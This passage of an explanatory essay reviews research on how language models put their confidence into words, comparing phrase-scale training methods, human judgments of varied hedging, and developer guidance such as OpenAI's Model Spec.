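When prompted to hedge precisely, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, so small trained models beat much larger models without this training on this measure. Training also raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 31% to 41% and Qwen3-8B's from 55% to 57%.

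The feedback raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.51 to 0.83, but it added only 0.07 for each of the other three models. Liu and colleagues also report that plain reinforcement learning often made models write gibberish after an unclosed formatting tag. Some of Qwen3-8B's gain may therefore come from preventing broken output, which is useful but separate from improving the model's sense of its own confidence.

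The preparatory stage also accounted for much of the improvement. On its own, it raised Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.72, half the total gain. Without it, Qwen3-8B reached only about 0.69, although Llama lost just a few hundredths. The stage's contribution complicates the claim that the models learned from one dataset and generalised to nine others, since its examples came from all ten and included target numbers. The choice of dataset for the reinforcement stage mattered little. When the researchers replaced PopQA with mathematics problems, questions about false statements, or a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, both 8B models scored 0.80 or 0.81.

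The method is sensitive to its settings. Llama's score fell to 0.74 when the researchers required numbers to be within 0.05 of internal confidence instead of 0.10, and to 0.76 when they multiplied by 2 + Z. Both are below the 0.77 from plain reinforcement learning. The researchers compared these variants on the same ten datasets that produced the main results, so 0.84 is probably a little high, but similar gains on the Qwen models suggest that the improvement is real.

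### From the number to the wording

The second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites each answer using a phrase table built from two sets of human ratings, one from a survey of how people interpret probability words and the other from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*. The table sorts phrases by average rating into bins 0.05 wide. For a sentence with a confidence of 0.72, the model gets 20 phrases drawn at random from the 0.70–0.75 bin. It removes any existing hedges, adds one or more of the 20 phrases, and adapts the style to a description of the audience.

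The second set of ratings covers much more varied language than the fixed lists in older studies. Four models wrote hedged answers at five levels of confidence, and paid online workers rated 10,000 of them from 0 to 100, with five ratings each. The benchmark keeps only ratings within one standard deviation of the average for the intended level, which cut 50,000 ratings to 12,762. It then keeps only expressions with at least three remaining ratings, which left 1,622. Only 64 of these expressed high confidence, compared with 988 at the moderate level. The standard-deviation rule removes honest disagreement along with careless ratings, so the remaining ratings make the phrases look clearer than they are to ordinary readers.

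The bins are also narrower than the typical error in the numbers sorted into them. A score of 0.84 means that the stated number differs from the estimated internal confidence by 0.16 on average, or about three bins. Part of that gap is sampling noise in the estimate, but a sentence with an internal confidence of 0.70 could still easily get a phrase from the 0.55 or 0.85 bin. In early tests, bins of 0.10 worked about as well.

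Rewriting hardly changed the faithfulness scores, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both rewrote the sentences and judged how sure they sounded. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* tested a similar judging prompt with GPT-5 and found a mean squared error of 278 against human ratings, a typical error of about 17 points out of 100. Gemini's prompt is newer, has more worked examples and may be more accurate. The results don't seem to depend on Gemini doing both jobs, because GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B did about as well as rewriters.

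Some sentences don't suit an added confidence phrase. In one example of a faithful answer, the model writes that it doesn't have information about who wrote the film *Blackball*. The stated confidence is 0.38 and the internal confidence is 0.35, so the sentence counts as a success. Adding a phrase for 0.38 would produce something like "I possibly don't know", which is of little use to the reader.

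For a given likelihood, the method produces phrases of similar strength but deliberately varies the wording. It draws phrases at random from each bin, and the rewriter is prompted not to repeat hedges. Random variation can be consistent if the mix of phrases stays the same, but the rewriter also chooses phrases to suit the audience, so the mix changes by design. Whether it should is disputed. There are too many phrases for a reader to learn a specific meaning for each, so the reader has to rely on understanding them as the average rater did.

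### What the human judges preferred

To test the wording, Liu and colleagues asked three graduate students who work with language models to compare it with the output of an earlier method that uses nine fixed phrases. The students saw 120 examples, each with three answers from each method to the same question. Counting ties as half a win, the new method won 98% of comparisons for variety, 98% for naturalness, 95% for helpfulness and 96% for suitability to the context. The students agreed closely, with a score of 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

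The instructions defined variety as a merit and told the students to mark down formulaic or repetitive hedging, so an assistant that always used the same phrase for the same likelihood would have lost on that criterion. For helpfulness, the students judged which answers would help a user decide how far to rely on them, but they didn't estimate any probabilities. The study therefore shows that the students liked varied hedges, but not whether they understood them better.

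It also doesn't show whether a phrase kept its meaning across subjects. Each set of questions had its own imagined user: a student revising for a general-knowledge exam, a doctoral researcher checking science, or a consultant whose clients need advice on sensitive topics. Because subject and audience changed together, it would have been hard to tell which one caused any difference in wording between the sets.

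### Training a model to write the phrase itself

The nine-phrase method comes from Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. They had a model answer each of 5,654 PopQA questions ten times. For each answer, they counted how many of the other nine contradicted it, converted that count into a confidence score, and looked up the matching phrase in a table. A second model worked the phrase into the answer, and they then trained the original model on the hedged answers. The method doesn't require knowing which answers are right.

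They based the table on a meta-analysis of how people interpret probability words, and later tested a second set of phrases:

| Internal confidence | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | impossible | highly improbable |
| 10–20% | almost impossible | improbable |
| 20–30% | unlikely | doubtful |
| 30–40% | somewhat doubtful | uncertain |
| 40–55% | possible | maybe |
| 55–70% | likely | reasonably possible |
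| 70–80% | quite likely | good chance |
| 80–90% | very likely | highly probable |
| 90–100% | certain | definite |

On PopQA, the faithfulness of OLMo2 13B, an open model, rose from 0.52 to 0.78. On two other sets of trivia and general-knowledge questions, it rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and 0.77. Asking the untrained model to hedge gave only 0.58 to 0.60. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. These scores use Yona and colleagues' version of the measure, on which a model that said "possible" in every answer would score about 0.75. However, the trained model used all nine phrases rather than settling on one in the middle.

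Of the methods discussed here, this one comes closest to a fixed mapping, since the training data always pair the same range of confidence with the same phrase. But the pairing is noisy because each estimate comes from comparing an answer with only nine others. An estimate of 70% is typically off by about 15 points, the width of the widest band in the table. The trained model also varies its phrasing somewhat. In five sampled answers about the director of the film *Anything Else*, four named Woody Allen, once as "certain", twice as "very likely" and once as "quite likely". These phrases are neighbours on the scale, but a model with a perfectly fixed rule would have used the same one each time it made the same claim.

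Eikema and colleagues also trained a version on data that switched at random between the two sets of phrases. Its faithfulness score was 0.80, the same as that of a version trained on the second set alone. They conclude that the method doesn't depend on the particular phrases. The result also shows that the score can't distinguish a model with one vocabulary from a model that alternates between two. The judge had the value of each phrase, but an ordinary reader might wonder whether "good chance" and "quite likely" meant different things.

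The phrases can also mislead readers when they describe the model's own best guess. On PopQA, the trained model attached "impossible" or "almost impossible" to more than half its answers. Someone who reads "it is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director" will take it as evidence against him, even though he may be the model's best guess. A person with so little confidence would normally say "I'm not sure, but perhaps Bryan Elsley".

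This may be one reason why Liu and colleagues measured less improvement when they applied the method to their own models. Over their ten datasets, it raised Llama 3.1 8B only from 0.60 to 0.66, and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.67. Eikema and colleagues gave their judge the phrase table as a key, which tests whether a model follows its own scale. Liu and colleagues asked how assertive a sentence would sound, which is closer to testing agreement with readers. The datasets also differed, and the original experiments covered only short factual questions.

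### Correcting the number before choosing the phrase

A third approach edits the model's answers without changing the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts with an estimate of confidence, which can come from the wording of the answer, the probabilities of its words or repeated sampling. Sampling worked best. If 14 of 20 sampled answers agree, the starting estimate is 70%.

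They then correct the estimate with a formula fitted to the first 30% of a dataset, where they know which answers are right. The formula shifts and stretches the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For example, if the formula subtracts 0.8 from the log-odds of an overconfident model, 90% becomes 80% and 70% becomes 51%. Finally, they search a list for the five phrases closest to the corrected value, and an open model from OpenAI uses those phrases to rewrite the answer.

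The list stores both an average and a range of readings for each phrase, so it can distinguish a phrase that everyone reads as 70% from one that some read as 50% and others as 90%. But the readers were three small language models, not people. The same models judged the rewritten answers, so the evaluation partly tests whether they agree with their own earlier ratings. The researchers did check these judges against the human ratings in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*.

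Yeh and colleagues use "faithfulness" differently from the other teams. They measure how much a reader would have to change an opinion formed from the answer's wording after learning whether the answer was right. The measure penalises confident errors most when the readers all agreed that the answer sounded confident. It doesn't use the model's internal confidence, so their results can't be compared with scores such as 0.84.

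With confidence estimated by sampling, the method reduced this measure of surprise across five models by an average of 22% on the MMLU exam and 66% on each of two other datasets, one on reading comprehension and one on common misconceptions. Calibration error fell by 45.0% to 58.7%. When the formula came from a different dataset, surprise still fell by 36% to 66%, and calibration error by 30% to 62%. The gains were less reliable when confidence was estimated from the wording. On MMLU, that version reduced surprise by 11% on average, with a standard deviation of 19 points across models, so it probably increased surprise for some models.

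When the rewriter received the target confidence without the list of suggested phrases, the judges' readings of its sentences followed the target much less closely. A model may therefore need help putting even an accurate confidence number into words.

A given target always brings up the same five phrases, so this method allows less variety than a random draw of 20, though variety is not one of its goals. Fitting a separate formula to each subject changes what the phrases are consistent with. Suppose 70% of a model's sampled answers agree on a history question and 70% agree on a medical one, but answers with that level of agreement are right 60% of the time in history and 90% in medicine. Separate formulas give the medical answer a much stronger phrase, so the wording is consistent with the chance of being right but not with internal confidence. Using one formula for both subjects does the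 reverse.

### The same confidence in different subjects

None of the three projects directly tested whether a model uses phrases consistently across subjects. They report a score for each dataset, and a model can score similarly on two datasets while wording the same confidence differently. Suppose a model overstates its confidence by 0.16 in history and understates it by 0.16 in medicine. Its faithfulness is 0.84 in both, but it would express an internal confidence of 0.70 as 0.86 in history ("very likely" on the nine-phrase scale) and as 0.54 in medicine ("possible").

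The closest evidence comes from a breakdown that Liu and colleagues made to study their choice of training questions. It shows the faithfulness of Llama 3.1 8B on answers with similar internal confidence in four datasets, after reinforcement learning without the metacognitive feedback:

| Internal confidence | PopQA | SimpleQA | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
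| 0.2–0.3 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

In the top row, the model's internal confidence is close to zero, so it has almost no room to understate that confidence and nearly all of the gap must be overstatement. Its stated confidence for these answers was therefore around 0.28 on SimpleQA and 0.46 on MMLU. A fixed phrase scale would turn the first into "unlikely" and the second into "possible", although the model was equally unsure in both cases. The MMLU figure may rest on few answers, since models tend to be more confident on that exam. The full method raised the model's average on MMLU from 0.75 to 0.81, so it may have narrowed this difference.

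All three teams have most of the data for a direct test. Eikema and colleagues' method would be the easiest to check because it has only nine phrases to count. For answers with an internal confidence between 55% and 70%, for instance, the share marked "likely" should be about the same in trivia, medicine and law. For methods with hundreds of phrases, the test would have to compare human ratings of the phrases instead.

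## Arguments for and against a fixed mapping

Eikema and colleagues trained a model to attach one phrase to each band of confidence, while Liu, Caciularu and colleagues varied the wording on purpose. A developer choosing between these approaches needs to know what a steady vocabulary does for readers. The case for it runs as follows:

1. People act differently depending on which uncertainty phrase a model uses.
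2. They make better decisions if they know how often claims with that phrase are right.
3. They can learn this, or correct for the model's habits, only if the habits are stable.
4. So a model should use similar phrases for similar likelihoods.

Ulmer and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a different reason. People tend to treat a chatbot that talks like a person as if it were one, so they expect it to use words for confidence fairly consistently, as most people do, and they trust it less when it doesn't.

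These steps don't require a phrase to have its ordinary meaning. As both marker studies assume, a stable private code would also work, because someone with a record of the model's answers could translate it.

### Whether phrases change what people do

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person, the Helper, knows the target pattern and tells an AI model, the Worker, which pieces to place. They showed 210 people recorded exchanges with GPT-4.1 as the Worker and asked them to take the Helper's role. For each move, participants estimated how likely it was that the piece was right, rated how confident the Worker sounded, and chose whether to accept the move or intervene. The Worker picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

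Each participant saw one of five versions:

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, plus hedges on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, plus hedges where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

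The hedges in the third row came from the researchers, who knew which moves were wrong. Participants accepted 34% of the hedged moves, compared with 59% among people who read the same descriptions without hedges. Those who read the hedges judged the moves about as well as participants who could see the board.

For the fourth row, the researchers used the same hedge wherever GPT-4.1's own estimate of its uncertainty passed a threshold. That estimate was a poor guide, since 69% of the moves it flagged were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. Even so, on the wrong moves it flagged, people's rating of how confident the Worker sounded fell from about 86 to 34 out of 100, almost exactly as much as with the well-placed hedges. Acceptance of hedged right moves fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of hedged wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, which could be due to chance.

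This study comes close to testing one phrase with two meanings. In one group a hedged move was always wrong, and in another it was right 31% of the time, but participants perceived the same amount of doubt in both. They never saw the consequences of their choices, so they had no way to learn how often hedged moves were right. The study does not show what people would do with money or health at stake, because participants only reported how they would respond in a puzzle.

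Poelitz and colleagues also cite Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), who found that phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people less confident in a model's answers and less willing to accept them. They also cite Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), who found that people accepted a system's recommendations more often when it displayed high confidence, but their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the system. Knowing how likely an answer is to be right therefore helps most when a reader can draw on another source, such as her own knowledge or a pharmacist.

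### Whether readers can learn a model's habits

Suppose a reader takes a phrase to mean a probability m in every subject, and claims with that phrase are right a share a of the time, where a may differ between subjects. If the subjects come up equally often, then

average squared error = (m − average of a)² + variance of a.

Experience can remove the first term by moving m towards the average. For anyone who gives the phrase one meaning everywhere, the second term shrinks only if the speaker uses the phrase more consistently.

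Take a reader who starts out believing that "likely" means 80%, and two models that use the word differently:

| Model | "Likely" claims right in history | "Likely" claims right in medicine | Squared error at first | Squared error after learning the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60% | 60% | 400 | 0 |
| Shifting | 60% | 90% | 250 | 225 |

The steady model is worse at first because it misleads the reader by 20 points every time. It becomes much better once she has learned to correct for this error, while the same amount of learning hardly helps with the other model. Consistency without calibration is therefore useful only if readers learn to make that correction.

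There is some evidence that people learn from experience how far to trust a system. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a system's stated confidence influenced whether people thought it was right, but the accuracy they observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answers. Chatbot users rarely observe accuracy, though, because they would have to check the answers. If answers containing a phrase are right 70% of the time, a reader would need to check about 80 of them to estimate that rate to within 10 points either way. Few people check that many answers containing "likely", and, according to research that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people scrutinise a model's output only when a mistake would be serious. They will therefore learn how reliable "likely" is mostly from questions where the stakes are high.

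Organisations are better placed to learn what a model's confidence words mean. A hospital that logs thousands of answers could work out how often a model is right when it says "likely" and display the figure beside the word. But with that much data it could also calculate a separate figure for each subject, and then it wouldn't need the model to use "likely" consistently across subjects. A stable private code, in which a model uses the words consistently but in its own way, matters most to people who have some record of a model's answers but too little to divide by subject, or whose questions belong to no obvious subject. Both marker studies found that models' codes drift, so no model has a stable one yet.

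A fixed mapping can also mislead every reader in the same way. If a million people read "likely" as 80% but the claims it describes are true only 60% of the time, they will all check those claims too little, and their mistakes will not cancel out. However, the developer could correct the error for all of them at once by retraining the model or publishing the true figure. No single figure could correct the error if "likely" meant 60% in one subject and 90% in another.

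### Readers with meanings of their own

Listeners disagree about what a word means even when the speaker always uses it for the same level of confidence. Ulmer and colleagues report that speakers and listeners in earlier studies used "possible" for anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. This is a reason for a model to avoid "possible", but not to change the meaning of a clearer word from one conversation to the next, since that would add the model's variation to the readers'.

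A more serious objection is that listeners interpret the same phrase differently depending on the event. In the earlier experiments on snow forecasts and flu shots, readers interpreted a phrase according to how common the event was, so a word with a fixed value would convey different odds in different settings. Interpretation also depends on how severe the event is. Ulmer and colleagues describe an experiment by Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) in which people took "possible" to mean a higher chance of deafness than of insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. One explanation is that speakers hedge more out of politeness when the news is bad, and listeners allow for this by assuming that the odds are worse than they sound.

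If people expect bad news to be softened, a model that never softens it will mislead them. Suppose it writes that deafness is "possible", meaning a 30% chance. A patient who is used to tactful doctors might take this to mean 45%. To convey 30%, the model would need a weaker phrase for deafness than for equally likely insomnia, which would break the fixed mapping.

As the work on base rates suggested, some readers may respond strongly to context while others ignore it. A model that applied this remedy by compensating for the average shift would overcorrect for readers who ignore context. People who know they are talking to a machine might also stop allowing for tact, and a model that had learned to compensate for that allowance would then be wrong for nearly everyone.

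### A film date and a drug interaction

Suppose a model is 80% sure that a film came out in 1994, and 80% sure that two medicines are safe to take together. Under a fixed mapping, it writes "probably" in both answers. Many people would want the medical answer to sound more doubtful, because a mistake there could kill someone.

A reader should check an answer when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the harm an error would do, exceeds the effort of checking. Suppose "probably" means a 20% chance of error, and checking takes 1 unit of effort, measured on the same scale as harm. If a wrong film date does 2 units of harm, the expected harm from not checking is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so she should use the date without checking. If a wrong answer about the medicines does 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 200, so she should check. "Probably" should lead to opposite actions in the two cases,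 and it will if she knows how much harm an error would do.

Weakening the medical phrase to "might be safe" would encourage her to check, but it would also remove useful information. Suppose she has to choose between two painkillers tonight, and the model is 80% sure that the first is safe with her other medicine and 50% sure that the second is. If the model says "might be safe" about both, she cannot tell which is the better choice.

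The user may not know that the combination can cause internal bleeding, in which case she will treat "probably safe" much as she treats "probably 1994". The model can warn her while keeping its usual word for the odds: "They are probably safe together, but a bad reaction could cause serious bleeding, so ask a pharmacist first." The main risk is that a hurried reader stops at "probably safe". The model could lower that risk by putting the warning first, or by writing that there is "a real chance, perhaps one in five", of a dangerous interaction. "Probably safe" and "a real chance" of danger describe the same odds here, so a phrase scale alone does not settle which the model should use.

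The scale also needs to cover answers with no hedge. Most people who were 80% sure a film came out in 1994 would say "1994". If a model hedges only when the doubt matters to the reader, an unhedged answer could mean 80% confidence for films and 99% for medicines. Models leave most answers unhedged, so this inconsistency would affect far more answers than any confusion between "likely" and "probably".

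A developer could set one cut-off for every subject, so that the model hedges whenever it is less than, say, 95% sure. That would fill casual conversations with unnecessary doubts. A cut-off that rises with the stakes is closer to how people talk, but it works only when the reader and the model agree about the stakes. Someone who copies a film's release date from a casual chat into a printed quiz book has more to lose from an error than the model assumed. A reasonable compromise would be for the model to consider the stakes when deciding whether to mention its doubt, but to choose its wording based only on how likely it is to be right.

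### Whether numbers would do better

If "probably" always means 80%, the model could just write "80%". Listeners tend to prefer numbers, and Ulmer and colleagues report that speakers in medicine and intelligence analysis do too, especially when the consequences are serious. Readers of intelligence reports also understood the official meanings of probability words best when the numbers appeared beside them.

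Numbers also have drawbacks. People treat round numbers as approximate and others as exact, so "82%" looks like a measurement that the model never made. Readers with weak number skills may misinterpret them. The wording around a number also matters. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Løhre and Teigen in which statements such as "It is 60% certain" seemed more trustworthy and statements such as "I am 60% certain" seemed more agreeable and engaging. A vague word can also be useful because it shows readers that the estimate is rough.

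The larger limitation is that a number clarifies what the model means but doesn't make it right. Even after reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues' model stated similar percentages on two tests where its accuracy was very different. Replacing those percentages with a phrase would not have made the inconsistency worse. Where a decision depends on the odds, as with the medicines, "probably (around 80%)" seems better than either the word or the number alone, provided that the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy in that subject.

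### Consistent for whom

Critics also argue that a fixed mapping would sound mechanical, and the graduate students who judged Liu, Caciularu and colleagues' method preferred varied hedges. This objection is weak, because a consistent model can still alternate between near-synonyms.

Consistency is harder to reconcile with adapting the wording to the audience. Ulmer and colleagues want models to do both. They argue that people with different tolerances for risk will act differently on the same hedge, so a model should adapt to each user, for example by learning from how the user acted on earlier advice. How much the two aims conflict depends on whether the model must be consistent for one user, across users or across its own versions.

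The arguments for and against a fixed mapping hardly conflict when a model is talking to a single user. Poelitz and colleagues describe research in which pairs of people had to identify odd shapes for each other. The pairs settled on shared names, needed fewer words as they went on, and tended to keep the names even when more efficient ones were available. A model with a memory could similarly settle on a vocabulary with each user. If one person hears "likely" as 60% and another hears it as 80%, the model could describe an 80% chance as "very likely" to the first and "likely" to the second, and both would understand it correctly. The model would need to ask each person how they read the word, and the early experiments found that people's answers are fairly stable.

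Adapting confidence words to each user causes problems when people share or compare answers. If a nurse and a pharmacist on the same ward ask the same question, and the model tells one "likely" and the other "very likely", they will think its confidence changed when they compare notes. The same problem arises when one person generates a report that ten others read. A shared scale is better for text that many people will see, while a personal one suits private conversation. But a model often has no way to determine which kind of text it is writing, since people forward private answers too.

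Consistency is hardest to keep across model versions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that in May 2026 the company updated the response style of GPT-5.5 Instant, a model already in use in ChatGPT, to make it easier to read and more natural in conversation. A change like that could alter how often a model hedges, or which words it uses, without most users noticing. Anyone who had learned how confident the old version was when it used a particular phrase would then misread the new one.

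The best reason to tie the mapping to ordinary usage from the start is that a developer would not want to preserve an old model's odd habits forever, such as using "likely" to mean 50%. A new model can follow a public scale as easily as an old one, whereas users would have to relearn a private scale after every update. Answers can still change between versions under a consistent mapping. If a new model knows more chemistry, it should say "almost certainly" where the old one said "probably".

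### What developers ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) asks models to express uncertainty in conversational language, without percentages or confidence intervals unless a user or developer requests them. Its sample phrases include "I don't know" and "I'm not sure" for when the model has no leading guess, and "I think", "I believe" and "It might be" for when it has a guess with a decent chance of being wrong. Other phrases, such as "If my sources are correct", give the reason for the doubt.

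This is much looser than a phrase scale. It has no numbers, and it groups "I think" with "It might be", which many readers would take as weaker. It does set some limits. In one example, a user asks for the MD5 hash of an obscure word, a 32-character string that a model is very unlikely to guess. OpenAI counts a wrong guess that begins "I believe it's" as a violation and wants the model to say that it isn't sure. In another, the model has memorised the right hash, and adding "If I remember correctly" counts as a minor fault.

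OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model should communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence the user's behaviour, and should be more explicit about it when the stakes are high. That fits a policy of hedging below a certain level of confidence and raising that level as the stakes rise. "More explicit" could mean a weaker phrase or a fuller explanation, and the medicines example suggests that the explanation is the better reading.

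OpenAI also ranks outcomes, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking does not show how much worse each outcome is than the one before, which affects whether a model should hedge. Suppose the five outcomes score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. A model with a probability p of being right has an expected score of 4p if it answers confidently, 1 + 2p if it hedges and 2 if it declines. It should therefore answer confidently when p is above 50% and decline when p is below 50%, so hedging is never the best choice.

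If a confident wrong answer scores −10 instead, hedging is best between 50% and about 92%. If it scores −1,000, which might suit the medicines, the model should hedge at anything up to 99.9%. A model with an 80% chance of being right would therefore state the film date plainly under the first set of scores but hedge about the medicines under the last. The same ranking can justify very different confidence levels for an unhedged answer.

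Declining to answer is also more useful when the model can better separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with a typical ability to do this. The model was wrong 25% of the time and had to discard 52% of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. If a model hedges instead, the user can keep those answers as possibilities to check.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganised the Model Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the company did so because it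 thinks the form of an answer should suit each user's language, culture and preferences.

How this applies to uncertainty phrases depends on whether they count as style or as part of honesty. If they are style, the model may adapt them to the user, but if they are part of honesty, the odds they convey should not depend on who is asking. A personal vocabulary can satisfy both readings if the words vary while the odds each reader understands stay the same. Wording that made an 80% claim sound like 95% to one user and 60% to another would fail the honesty requirement. It would also be hard to reconcile with another line in the revision, reported in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation.

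Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. A commitment to honesty could keep a model from sounding surer than it is, but its developer would still need a convention to settle whether 70% is "likely" or "very likely".

Training can also work against written guidance. Ulmer and colleagues cite research on reward models, which score a model's answers during training according to human preferences. The reward models scored plain statements higher than ones with added certainty, and gave negative scores to statements that expressed doubt. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that measure how closely the models follow it. To cover phrase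 consistency, the tests would have to compare answers that a model gives with the same internal confidence.
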